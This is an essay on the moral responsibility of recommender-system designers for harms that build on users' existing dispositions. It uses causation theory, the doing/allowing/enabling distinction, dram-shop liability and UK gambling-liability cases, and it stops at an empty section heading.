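# Amplifying a disposition versus causing an outcome: the moral responsibility of recommender designers

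## What it means to amplify something that was already there

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube, or almost everything on TikTok's main page. Most large platforms rank items for engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch, react or stay. Critics blame the designers (the company, and the people in it who choose what a recommender optimises and which features it has) for harms that range from political violence to compulsive use. Defenders often answer that these harms come from dispositions the users already had. The dispute is a new case of an old problem in moral philosophy and law, about people who supply or encourage someone already inclined to act.

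Two imaginary users join a platform in the same week. One is a fifty-year-old man who lost his job a year earlier when his plant closed, and who already blames immigrants for it. The other is a nineteen-year-old student who already picks up her phone when she cannot sleep and stays on it longer than she meant to. Six months later, the man's feed consists largely of posts about immigrants and crime, and the student watches short videos until three in the morning. He then attacks a stranger and she fails her year, but his resentment and her habit both began before they joined the platform.

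The designers have a serious defence. The software chose posts about immigrants because of the man's own clicks, not because anyone at the company wrote a rule favouring them. If he had clicked on football, it would have filled his feed with football. Other people wrote the posts, and he could have found them by searching. Many users with similar resentments saw similar feeds and hurt nobody. An engineer who overruled his clicks would have been deciding what a grown man ought to read. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan (2023) finds two similar principles in the thinking of Facebook's engineers. The first is that the system should be neutral towards all content that breaks no rule. The second is that "the algorithm knows best", so if users really want more or less of something, the data will show it.

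The defense is that the user already had the tendency. Its strength depends partly on what ranking does to a tendency, and partly on whether one cause of a harm can stop another from counting.

### How engagement ranking works

When the man opens the app, the software first uses a fast, rough method to narrow the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model then estimates how likely he is to engage with each one. According to Narayanan, the model on most major platforms essentially bases this estimate on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly because they engaged with the same things before. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their engagement with more than half a million videos. The software sorts the candidates by score, then makes some corrections, for instance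 to stop one author or topic from dominating the page.

Companies rank by engagement because they can measure it immediately for every post, through clicks and swipes. They may care more about revenue, or about whether people are glad they joined, but they have no good way to link either to a single post shown at a single moment.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of sorting. Out of 300 candidate posts, 60 feed the man's grievance and 240 concern other things. He clicks 12% of the grievance posts he sees and 8% of the others, and he reads 40 posts a day. A chronological feed with the two kinds evenly mixed shows him 8 grievance posts and 32 others. A feed sorted by predicted clicks puts all the grievance posts first, so all 40 posts he reads are grievance posts. He is only one and a half times as likely to click a grievance post as another post, but he now sees five times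 as many of them. The company's gain is much smaller, since his expected clicks rise from about 3.5 a day to 4.8.

Real feeds are less extreme. Predictions vary from post to post, so a very good football clip will beat a dull complaint, and corrections for variety break up runs of similar posts. Click rates are also lower. Narayanan puts engagement at under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. But sorting still turns a small difference in score into a large difference in position. Narayanan describes a version of this effect for creators, in which an item 10% more engaging than another may end up with a hundred times the reach because the difference compounds.

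Ranking can also create a feedback loop. After one day on the ranked feed, the man has clicked on about five posts, all of them grievance posts, because the feed showed him nothing else. On the chronological feed, he would have clicked on about one grievance post and two or three other things. Unless the engineers correct for what the software showed him, or have it try out other subjects (platforms do some of both), the next estimate of his taste will rest partly on the earlier ranking. "We only gave him what he clicked on" is then true but incomplete. Narayanan thinks the choice between blaming users and blaming the algorithm is a false one, because most of these effects emerge from the two together. He also thinks researchers are not yet close to observing the loops in full.

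For the student, the feed increases the time she spends watching, and the subject of the videos hardly matters. Platforms learn mostly from actions that take no thought, such as letting a video run, and Narayanan argues that such signals capture quick, automatic reactions at the expense of considered ones. This weakens the claim that the feed gives people what they want. The student wants both to see the next video and to be asleep, but only watching the video produces data. A company can test whether a change in ranking makes people open the app less often the next day, but it has far more difficulty learning that someone regrets, half a year later, how she spent her nights.

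### Amplification and the choice of baseline

Both users already had a disposition, a tendency that shows itself under suitable conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if no one ever drops it. Likewise, a person may hold a grievance for decades without acting violently, and a weak habit may stay weak. The fact that someone had the disposition therefore does not settle what turned it into harm.

Amplification is an increase in the exposure or strength of something that already exists, measured against a stated baseline. The term comes from signal processing and is still vague when applied to algorithms, according to an essay on algorithmic amplification from the Knight First Amendment Institute. If every reproduction of speech counts as amplification, calling something amplification is no longer a meaningful criticism. But if the term covers only departures from some standard feed, whatever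 happens on that feed is treated as neutral.

Exposure and strength need separate evidence. The man's exposure to grievance posts rose fivefold, by construction, but whether he grew angrier and whether that anger led to an assault are separate questions. Howard (2024) argues in *The Ethics of Social Media* that platforms have a moral duty to moderate content, and distinguishes two ways they can increase exposure. A platform can amplify a post by showing it to more people, or it can flood particular users' feeds with posts of one kind, even if the total audience for such posts stays the same. Flooding, which is what happened to the man, crowds out people who would have answered back.

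The size of the increase depends on the baseline. The man went from 8 grievance posts a day to 40 if the baseline is the chronological feed, and from 2 to 40 if it is a feed of only friends and pages he follows, where perhaps one post in twenty touches on immigrants. If the baseline is a rival company's feed that also ranks by clicks, the number stayed at 40 and the designers amplified nothing. Howard accepts that the choice is arbitrary within a range of plausible options. He notes that even hosting a post amplifies it compared with not hosting it, and he proposes one baseline: a platform where people find a post only by following or searching for its author.

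For questions of responsibility, the comparison should be with something the designers could have built and had reason to consider, since the complaint is that they chose one design over another. On this view, a rival's identical feed is a poor baseline, because it would let every company in an industry excuse itself by pointing to the others. A chronological feed is a better baseline, but it is not neutral. Narayanan points out that it is an algorithm too and also favours people who already have a large following, and he doubts that a mainstream platform could now offer only a chronological feed. A ranked feed with a different objective may often be the fairest comparison, although a chronological feed has the advantage of being simple and familiar.

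### Causes, conditions and other people's choices

The but-for test counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it by far the dominant explicit test of causation in the law of crimes and civil wrongs in English-speaking countries. Under this test, the ranked feed did not cause the man's attack if he would have attacked someone without it.

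This works badly in cases of overdetermination, where more than one factor was enough to produce the outcome. If two hunters shoot the same person at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. An earlier entry in the same encyclopedia describes a difficulty more relevant to recommenders, since reading a feed is more like taking advice. People usually act for several reasons, and an observer may see that advice contributed to a decision without being able to show that the person would have decided otherwise without it.

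J. L. Mackie offered a less strict account of causation. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators attribute to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, though another set could also have been sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of a result *P* if "(*A* and *X*) or *Y*" is necessary and sufficient for *P*, while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. For *A* to have caused *P* on a given occasion, *A* and *X* must both have been present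 and, as a rule, *Y* absent.

Let *P* be the man's attack, *A* the ranked feed, *X* his grievance and whatever else the attack required (such as a knife or a bad week), and *Y* every other route to the same attack. If the feed was a necessary part of the combination of *A* and *X*, so was the grievance. The formula gives both the same standing and does not separate a real cause from background. Epidemiologists reason the same way about disease. The *Educational note* on types of causes describes Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model, in which several component causes suffice for an illness only when they act together.

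The designer and the critic may each find it natural to name a single cause because they are making different comparisons, and each may be right about their own. Mackie calls the range of cases within which one looks for a difference the causal field. "What causes influenza?" has one answer if the field is human beings in general and another if it is people already exposed to the virus. Similarly, grievance stands out when violent users are compared with all other users. It doesn't explain why some aggrieved users turn violent and others do not, because they all have a grievance.

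Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes dependence, where one event would not have happened without another, from production, where one event brings another about. Hall discusses a case in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, since without it there would have been no forest left to burn, but only the lightning produced the fire. A recommender can stand in either relation to harm. If the man reads a post, works himself up and goes out with a knife, a chain of events leads from the post to the attack, though it runs through his own decision. If the flood of posts kept him from seeing his cousin's reply, which would have calmed him, the attack depends on the ranking in the way the fire depends on the rain. Dependence of this kind matters in law, where someone who stops a lifeguard from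 reaching a swimmer often counts as a cause of the drowning.

The designers' best argument on causation concerns the intervening agent, a person whose free choice stands between someone else's earlier act and the harm. The argument comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they wanted to separate the necessary factors that count as causes for legal responsibility from those that do not, and they thought ordinary speech already made this distinction. On their account, a cause is either something abnormal or a deliberate human choice. So when a later person freely sets out to do harm, the harm is attributed to him, and earlier contributions count only as background circumstances. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both principles in recent experimental psychology. This evidence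 concerns how people assign causes and leaves open whether they should assign responsibility the same way.

The law applies this rule only under certain conditions, which matter a good deal for recommenders. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the later person must act with serious fault, usually intending the harm or at least being reckless about it. He must be free of coercion and a responsible agent, which excludes the very young, the insane and the very drunk. He must also act independently of any motive that the earlier party supplied. The man with the knife easily meets most of these conditions, but it is doubtful whether he meets the one about motive. He had his reason before he joined, but the feed may have given him a stronger one, or a target. The student fits the rule poorly, since she intends no harm to anyone, including herself.

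The law treats a disposition very differently from an intervening choice. Under the thin-skull rule, a person who wrongly injures someone with an unusually fragile skull is responsible for the whole injury, because the fragility was there before the blow. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, a later deliberate act may cut off responsibility, but a state of affairs already in place does not. "He chose to do it" is therefore a much better defence than "He was like that when he came to us", because it points to a later act rather than an existing state. The analogy with the thin skull is limited, because the rule concerns a weakness in the victim. The student was the victim here, but the grievance was the attacker's, and a court would look at his choice before it looked at his state of mind six months earlier.

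Some reject the view that a person's free choice relieves those who acted earlier of responsibility. Critics of Hart and Honoré say their criteria are too vague to settle hard cases, and that what best explains a harm need not determine who is responsible for it. Howard holds that gunmen and online abusers are responsible for what they do, but that this does not excuse manufacturers and platforms. Another approach treats an earlier act as a cause only if it raised the probability of the harm. On this view, if someone wrongly blocks a footpath and a walker has to go along a canal and falls in, blocking the path caused the injury. But wrongly delaying a passenger who then boards a plane that crashes does not cause the passenger's injury, because the delay did not make a crash more likely. By this test, ranking that raises the risk of violence is clearly a cause of the violence that follows.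 The test is harder to accept if a stranger deliberately pushes the walker into the canal, because most people would blame the stranger.

Some accounts of responsibility do not require that the designers caused the harm themselves. Enabling harm means removing an obstacle to it or supplying the means for it, without carrying it out. Complicity is responsibility for wrongly contributing to, or taking part in, another person's wrong.

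A person can help cause harm without being morally responsible for it. In Howard's example, a taxi driver takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight. The ride was among the causes, but nobody blames the driver, who could not have known. The moral responsibility of designers depends on what they could foresee, what else they could have done, and what they and everyone who uses the platform would lose under the alternative. The law can also hold people responsible for harm they did not cause. An employer, for example, may have to pay for harm that an employee caused. Showing that the ranking was a cause would therefore rebut one defence but leave these questions open.

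### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a disposition and a ranking can both contribute to an outcome. A platform has 100 million users, 1 million of whom hold a strong grievance. Each of those 1 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a violent act in a given year on a chronological feed, and a 3 in 10,000 chance on a ranked feed. For everyone else, the chance is 1 in 10 million on either feed.

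On the chronological feed, the million aggrieved users commit 100 violent acts a year and the other 99 million commit about 10. On the ranked feed, the aggrieved users commit 300 and the others still commit about 10. For comparison, the table shows the result if nobody held the grievance and all 100 million users had the lower risk.

| Violent acts a year | Nobody holds the grievance | 1 million users hold it |
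|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 10 | about 110 |
| Ranked feed | 10 | about 310 |

Of the 310 acts, about 10 would have happened without either the grievance or the ranked feed, about 100 needed only the grievance, and about 200 needed both. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one would therefore prevent about 200 acts (65%), and removing the grievance while keeping the ranked feed would prevent about 300 (97%). These shares add up to more than 100% because the 200 acts that needed both factors are counted in each. Someone who attributes the acts to the disposition is right about nearly all of them, but hasn't yet given a reason to think the ranking wasn't also a cause. A critic who blames the ranking alone overlooks the grievance, without which the ranking would add no acts.

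The table shows that the two factors interact, because the ranking adds 200 acts in one column and none in the other. The total above 100% does not prove this by itself. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper on shift work, warns that such shares do not add up in general, and that their sum can exceed 100% even when the causes do not reinforce each other.

The same figures show why the ranking can be a cause of violence even though most aggrieved users who saw the ranked feed hurt nobody. Of the million aggrieved users, 999,700 hurt nobody on the ranked feed, compared with 999,900 on the chronological feed. If the rarity of violence ruled out the ranking as a cause, it would also rule out the grievance, which all of these users hold, and the violence would have no cause.

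A different baseline changes the answer. If the realistic alternative was a milder ranked feed with a risk of 2 in 10,000, the designers' choice accounts for about 100 of the 310 acts, or 32%.

None of this shows which attacks were the extra ones. If the ranked feed never held anyone back, any one of the 300 attacks by aggrieved users has a two in three chance of being among the additional 200, and nobody can say more than that without other evidence. Asking the attacker would not settle this, because he may quote the posts he read even if he would have attacked without them. The ranked feed may also have held some people back. If it kept 50 would-be attackers at home scrolling, then 250 of the attacks depended on it, though the total rose by only 200. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins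 drew between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, which the exposure helped bring about. This distinction is close to Hall's division between dependence and production. Some of the men who would have attacked someone anyway may still have set out because of a particular post.

Under certain conditions, a company could therefore know that its ranking added to the violence, even though no victim's family could show that it caused their particular attack. If the company assigned its users at random to the two feeds, it would expect about 155 violent acts in one half and 55 in the other, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. To conclude that its ranking added some 200 attacks a year, it would have to be able to match accounts to crimes, and the users in one half would have to have no influence on those in the other. Narayanan notes that this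 second condition fails when harm spreads through a society.

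## The bartender: serving someone already inclined to drink too much

A man who often drinks too much orders another whisky, the bartender pours it, and on the way home the man drives into a pedestrian. The bartender didn't cause the man's tendency to drink too much or drive the car, but in many American states the pedestrian may be able to sue the bar under what lawyers call dram-shop liability. According to The Community Guide's *Task Force finds commercial liability an effective strategy to reduce alcohol-related harms*, an announcement from a US collection of public-health reviews, such laws make businesses that sell alcohol liable for harm that their intoxicated or underage customers cause.

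Courts once tended to reject claims against alcohol sellers on the ground that the drinking, not the sale, caused the harm. Dram-shop laws set aside this argument from the intervening agent for alcohol sellers, under conditions that vary by state. A common condition is that the customer was visibly intoxicated when served, typically shown by signs such as slurred speech or an unsteady walk. Because the test concerns the customer's state that evening, a bartender does not have to work out who is an alcoholic, and serving a known heavy drinker his first beer of the night usually breaks no rule.

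The typical claimant is a third party, such as the pedestrian. Many states bar an adult drinker from suing over his own injuries, or make it much harder, because he chose to drink. In the previous section's examples, this distinction would favour the stranger whom the aggrieved man attacked over the student who failed her year. The intervening-agent test favours the student, because the man meant harm and she did not. Only the pedestrian has a strong claim under both, since he did not choose the drinking and the driver did not mean to hit him.

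### What the laws did to road deaths

Rammohan and colleagues published a systematic review of 11 studies of dram-shop laws in 2011, summarised by Public Health Law Research at Temple University. In the six studies that looked at alcohol-related road deaths, the median fall was 6.4% where bars faced liability, with estimates ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%. Road deaths from all causes fell by less. Managers and servers probably watch drunk and underage customers more closely when they may have to pay for the damage.

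These estimates come from comparing states and years, but a state that makes bars liable may also be getting tougher on drunk driving in other ways. One study in the evidence table of The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* covered the contiguous states from 1982 to 1988 and found a 2.5% fall in the death rate of night-time drivers, but its model allowed for only a limited set of other drunk-driving laws. The Community Guide also warns that many of the studies predate widespread restrictions on dram-shop liability, so the effect of the present laws is uncertain. CDC (2011), the US public-health agency, noted the review's call for more research when announcing it.

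The 6.4% measures the effect of a liability rule, not the share of deaths to which bars contribute. Bars in states with liability still overserve some people, and many drunk drivers drank at home. But the figure does suggest that sellers can reduce harm that depends on other people's choices, if they have a reason to try. Whether they have a moral duty to try, apart from what the law requires, depends partly on what kind of act pouring the drink is.

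### Three views of enabling

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. It would be wrong to break a stranger's arm to save two other people from broken arms, but it may be acceptable to save those two and let the stranger's arm break. The bartender fits neither label well, because he did more than a passer-by who fails to take a drunk man's keys, but he didn't run anyone over himself.

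Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished two ways of allowing something to happen. A person may refrain from preventing it, as when he leaves a tap running, or he may remove an obstacle holding it back, as when he pulls a plug or opens a door to let an animal out. Foot described removing an obstacle as roughly equivalent to enabling. Her other example was giving someone money to get back on his feet, which is closer to the bartender's case because the bartender also supplies something.

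In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, Rickless (2011) argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a case that favours this view. A doctor has just put a patient on a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. The first patient dies as a result of the doctor's action, but it seems natural to say that the doctor let him die.

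Other cases point the opposite way. A man leaps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy snatches the net away. The enemy seems to have killed him. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, is one of several philosophers who treat many such acts as no different from doing harm. On his test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone who withdraws a protection merely allows harm only if he provided it himself and it either needed more from him to continue or had not yet begun to work. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does not merely allow the death. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that moving the net to save five other people would look much more like allowing harm.

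McMahan's test can classify two acts by the same bartender differently. Suppose he has been refusing to serve a drunk customer and then gives in. The refusal was his own and required his continued effort, so on this test he merely allows what follows. Now suppose the customer's friend has hidden the car keys behind the bar, and the bartender hands them back to the customer. The friend provided that protection and it was already working, so the bartender comes close to doing the harm himself. Most people would probably blame him more for returning the keys, although either act could lead to the customer hitting the same pedestrian.

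Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish enabling harm from both doing and allowing it. On their account, an agent does harm when a relevant action of his is connected to the victim by an unbroken causal process. He allows harm when the relevant fact is that he failed to do something. He enables harm when he took a relevant action but no such process connects it to the victim. Suppose a cart is rolling downhill towards a rock that would stop it, and someone removes the rock. He enables the harm that follows, since he acted, unlike a bystander, but did not set the cart rolling.

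Barry and Øverland argue from the victim's position that the victim would have been fine if the person who took the rock had never been there, whereas the absence of a mere bystander would have changed nothing. They conclude that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) treats enabling as a way of contributing to harm, and says it is particularly problematic to knowingly give others the means to do harm. This applies to the bartender more directly than the idea of removing an obstacle does. It also fits *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2015), which argues against the view Rickless defends. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that enabling is harder to justify than allowing, partly because people act on reasonable beliefs about which obstacles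 will stay in place. For example, someone might walk home at closing time trusting that bars stop serving drunk drivers.

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, thinks it matters who has a claim on an obstacle that would prevent harm. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor and a parked car would stop it. Bob does harm if he drives away Victor's car, but merely allows harm if the car is his own. Barry replies that Bob enables harm either way, but acts worse when he takes Victor's car because he violates Victor's property rights and would lose less by leaving the car where it was. They disagree here mostly about whether ownership belongs in the definition of doing harm or in the moral judgement that follows.

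Woollard's other objection is a bigger problem for applying the account to recommenders. Barry and Øverland explain an unbroken causal process through physical examples, in which someone pushes a cart, passing energy to it, or releases a cart that a rock was holding in place. Woollard asks what these two mechanisms have in common. She also points out that a donation by internet banking can be part of an unbroken sequence, and would prefer a more general analysis that covers such cases. She notes that Barry and Øverland do not try to extend theirs that far. A feed works by showing people things, so an analysis based on carts does not settle whether the man's feed did harm or enabled it.

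### What people say about the cart

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether non-philosophers draw the same distinction. In each of three experiments, 240 American users of Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read one story each about a cart that injures a man called Tom. In different stories, John pushed the cart, failed to stop it, put down a rock that kept Tom from getting out of the way, or removed a rock that would have stopped the cart. Each story had one version in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have acted otherwise, and another in which he did not know and nobody could have expected him to. Thirty people read each version.

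In the first experiment, participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". When John knew of the danger, 17% chose "allowing harm" if he pushed the cart, 90% if he failed to stop it, and 37% if he removed the rock. When he could not have known, 80% chose it for removing the rock. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an answer. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

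| What John did | Chose "enabling": John knew | Chose "enabling": John could not know | Compensation: John knew | Compensation: John could not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | 13% | 53% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Failed to stop it | 20% | 17% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Put a rock in Tom's way | 53% | 77% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Removed the rock that would stop the cart | 37% | 63% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

"Enabling" was the most common answer in both stories about rocks, although it beat "doing" by only one participant when John knowingly removed the rock. More than half the participants also called pushing the cart "enabling" when John could not have known about Tom, even though philosophers on all sides call this doing harm. Some of these participants were probably using "enabling" as a gentler word for harm without blame, which weakens the case that ordinary people have a separate causal category in mind.

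The compensation ratings matter more for the bartender. When John could not have known the danger, the average rating fell by 3.4 points for removing the rock and by 1.3 points for pushing the cart. Participants treated a knowing enabler about the same as someone who knowingly pushed the cart, and an unknowing enabler about the same as an unknowing bystander. The visible-intoxication rule works similarly, since liability for serving the same drink depends on what the bartender could see.

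The experiment gives this rule only indirect support. In the version where John knew the danger, he could also easily have acted differently, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two mattered. Also, none of the stories included a second person whose choice came after John's action and before the injury, as the drinker's choice to drive does.

### From the bar to the feed

The bartender can see the customer, he fills an order, and he can stop. All of this changes when a recommender takes his place.

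The bartender sees drunkenness, a temporary state with familiar signs. A recommender works from a record of behaviour, which can reveal more than any bartender would notice. Suppose the student's record shows that she watched until three in the morning on nine of the last ten nights, a sign about as plain as slurred speech. Perhaps nobody at the company looks at her record, and the software only predicts what she will watch next, without marking anything as a weakness. When John did not know about Tom, he was innocent only because nobody could have expected him to know. The designers do not have that excuse if a simple check of the company's own records would have revealed the pattern.

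The man's record is a weaker warning. It may show that he resents immigrants, but most people who do never attack anyone, whereas a visibly drunk person is a danger as soon as he starts to drive. The trigger in dram-shop law, visible intoxication, therefore fits her nights better than his anger, even though the law's preference for third parties would favour his victim.

Who chooses the next item also affects responsibility. A drinker has to ask for another whisky, but the student gets the next video without asking, and if it starts by itself she has to act to stop it. The designers have taken over a decision that a bar leaves to the customer. But alcohol damages the judgement a customer needs to refuse the next drink, and a video has no comparable chemical effect. By the legal test in the previous section, a very drunk customer may no longer count as a responsible agent, while the student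 still does, even though she is tired at two in the morning.

A bartender can refuse one person a drink and lose one sale. Designers with 100 million users cannot look at each of them, so they have to write a rule and accept that it will misjudge some. This scale also makes their decisions more important, because a careless rule affects every user it applies to, whereas a bartender who is careless about drunk customers endangers the people who come to his bar.

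### A bar that learns

In a hypothetical bar, an automatic system tracks each customer's drinking speed and refills glasses without waiting for an order. The owner has set it to sell as many drinks as possible. The system has learned that one regular usually stops after his third whisky but keeps drinking if a fourth is in front of him before he reaches for his coat, so it pours the fourth early. It pours sparkling water for a woman who likes that. Nobody programmed the system to look for weaknesses, and the regular is free to leave the glass untouched. One night he drinks six whiskies and hits a pedestrian while driving home.

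Rickless's view no longer applies well to this bar. He defines enabling as removing an obstacle that would have kept an existing sequence of events from ending in harm. An ordinary bartender who gives in to a drunk customer might just fit that definition, if his refusal counts as the obstacle. But the automatic bar has never refused service, and the regular was about to stop drinking anyway. In later work, Foot counted keeping a harmful sequence going, when it would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm. By her scheme, serving the fourth whisky early looks more like doing harm than allowing it, at least as far as the drunkenness is concerned.

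McMahan's test leads to a similar result. The regular's habit of stopping after three was his own protection, and it was working. The bar did not provide it, so overcoming it is hard to describe as merely withdrawing the bar's own help. The difficulty is that the enemy at the burning building physically removed the net, whereas the bar only put a glass on the counter and the regular lifted it himself.

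Barry and Øverland's category of enabling covers both the ordinary bartender and the automatic bar, because in each case the seller acted, and the customer's drinking and driving came between that action and the harm to the pedestrian. Enabling fits better than the other two categories, but the two sellers may still not be equally responsible. The automatic bar does more to bring about the drinking, and its owner could learn from his own records what the system is doing. The owner's part would be harder to assess if the regular had been sure to go on to another bar for his last three whiskies, but that is unlikely because he usually stopped after three. If the owner knew that a customer meant to hurt someone, the question would be whether he was complicit.

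Most customers drink safely, and they are entitled to object to being watched. A bartender who notices a stumbling customer uses only what anyone in the room can see. A system that looks for vulnerable customers has to keep a history of each person and draw conclusions that some of them would not want drawn. A platform already has much of the history, but a list of users with poor self-control would be a new and sensitive record that an insurer or an advertiser might pay for.

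Mistakes would also be common. Suppose that 1 million of a platform's 100 million users have serious trouble with late-night watching, and that a test flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 800,000 people who have the problem and 4.95 million who don't, so only about 14% of the flagged users would have it. Locking every flagged account at midnight would stop nearly 5 million people from doing something harmless that they had chosen to do, while turning off autoplay would only require them to tap the screen to see the next video.

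The charge of paternalism is strongest when the person being restricted is the one who would be harmed. Refusing a drunk driver another drink also protects the people he might hit. The student endangers mainly herself, and as an adult she may decide to stay up all night (children are different, and bars may not serve them at all). But she can still watch the next video if she has to choose it herself. The owner of the automatic bar could likewise go back to waiting for each customer to order, which would restrict nobody and require no list of heavy drinkers. This would annoy some customers who liked the quick refills, and he would lose sales.

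The research on bars does not establish how much annoyance or lost privacy a duty of care justifies. The Community Guide reports that its expert panel found no evidence on potential harms of dram-shop liability, but this does not show that there were none. The case for waiting to be asked is stronger than the case for watching every customer, because waiting protects the regular without anyone having to identify him.

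## The bookmaker: when the customer would have ruined himself anyway

The owner of the automatic bar might say that his regular would have drunk the last three whiskies somewhere else. William Hill, an English bookmaker, used a similar defence against a customer who said he had lost almost £2 million after asking it to stop taking his bets. The bookmaker won in the High Court in March 2008 and on appeal that December.

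### A promise on the telephone

The Court of Appeal's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008) concerned a greyhound trainer in Sunderland who for some years had made money by betting on greyhounds. By May 2006, when Calvert opened a telephone account with William Hill, he was a pathological gambler. A week later he staked £336,600 in just over four hours one evening. He finished £139,200 ahead, but the experience frightened him, and he rang to close the account for good. An employee closed it but did nothing to stop him from reopening it, and he reopened it within three weeks.

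On 5 June, after another spree, Calvert asked again. An employee called John offered him self-exclusion, under which a bookmaker refuses a customer's bets for a set period at the customer's request. John told him that the account was closed for six months and he could not open it "under any circumstances". But John never passed the request to the right department. Calvert stayed off William Hill's telephone line for two months, then opened a new account. By mid-December he had run out of money and people to borrow from. His losses included £347,333 bet on America to win the Ryder Cup.

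Calvert's lawyers argued first that bookmakers owe a general duty of care to problem gamblers. The High Court judge, Mr Justice Briggs, rejected this, starting from the principle that nobody has a general duty to stop others from harming themselves. According to the WLR Daily report of *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), a bookmaker was not liable for a problem gambler's losses even if it knew about the problem. But the judge accepted a narrower argument, that William Hill, through John, had taken on a responsibility to keep Calvert from betting by telephone for six months and had carelessly failed to do so.

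The claim then failed on causation. The judge agreed that Calvert would not have suffered these particular losses without William Hill's negligence. But he thought Calvert's real complaint was about his ruin and his worsening disorder, and that Calvert would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers by the end of 2007, only more slowly. Calvert was already a pathological gambler and his way of life depended on betting profits. He had opened an account with Betfair, a betting exchange, during the two months away, and his bank statements suggested more gambling than he admitted. In October he had turned down another offer of self-exclusion.

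On appeal, Calvert's counsel argued that Calvert was claiming specific losses and that the judge had answered a different question. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal because William Hill had undertaken only to keep him off its telephone line, not to stop him gambling. The court therefore had to take account of what he would probably have lost elsewhere when assessing his loss.

The Court of Appeal refused to rest its decision on Calvert's free choice. If someone has a duty to protect a person from himself, it makes little sense to say that the person's own act breaks the link between the failure and the harm. The House of Lords had reached that conclusion in an earlier case about a prisoner's suicide. The Court of Appeal also would not have reduced Calvert's damages because he was an addict before William Hill promised anything, since his addiction was the reason he had asked for help.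 It would have reduced them by 30% because he kept gambling through periods when he could have sought help. His choice to gamble and his existing addiction would therefore have given William Hill little defence if he had not been likely to lose the money anyway.

### What later rulings changed

Lee Gibson, a landlord, lost about £1.48 million on Betfair over ten years and sued the company. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2024. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*, the judge thought Gibson would have lost at least as much elsewhere, and did not accept that other operators would have spotted his problem and stopped him.

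In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of Gibson's claim because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. He had hidden his problem, shown Betfair evidence of his wealth, and told the company he was comfortable with his spending. The trial judge had also found that Betfair could hardly have identified a problem gambler from data alone at the time. The appeal judges left open whether that is still true with today's data analysis and declined to rule on duty or causation.

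In a third case, a company was accused of encouraging a customer as well as serving him. Luke Ashton took his own life in 2021 after a period of intense gambling on Betfair, and his family argued that its free bets and promotions had worsened his addiction. The Irish Times' *Flutter’s Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case* (2026) reported Betfair's reply that the family could not show that suspending his account would have stopped him from gambling to a similar level elsewhere.

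The High Court dismissed the family's claim in November 2026, on other grounds. According to Barrister Magazine's *High Court narrows gambling-operator duty*, the family had not proved that Ashton had a sufficiently severe gambling disorder, or that Betfair knew or should have known of the risk. But Mr Justice Swift did not rule out a duty to prevent severe gambling disorder in exceptional cases, where the operator is on notice that a customer has a recognised disorder or where the customer's behaviour shows a total loss of control. He also left in place the duty that arises when a company agrees to exclude a customer and then fails to do so.

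Targeted marketing is the part of gambling that most resembles a recommender. A gambler known in court as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data and the marketing it sent him. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he claimed that these made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. In Calvert's case, by contrast, the court thought his total loss would have been the same. But RTM's appeal was mainly about what a company must prove to show that a customer consented, according to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *RTM v Bonne Terre* reports that the court rejected a test that depended on the gambler's own state of mind. How much marketing adds to a compulsive gambler's losses is a separate question, and harder to answer from a single customer's account.

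### "Someone else would have done it"

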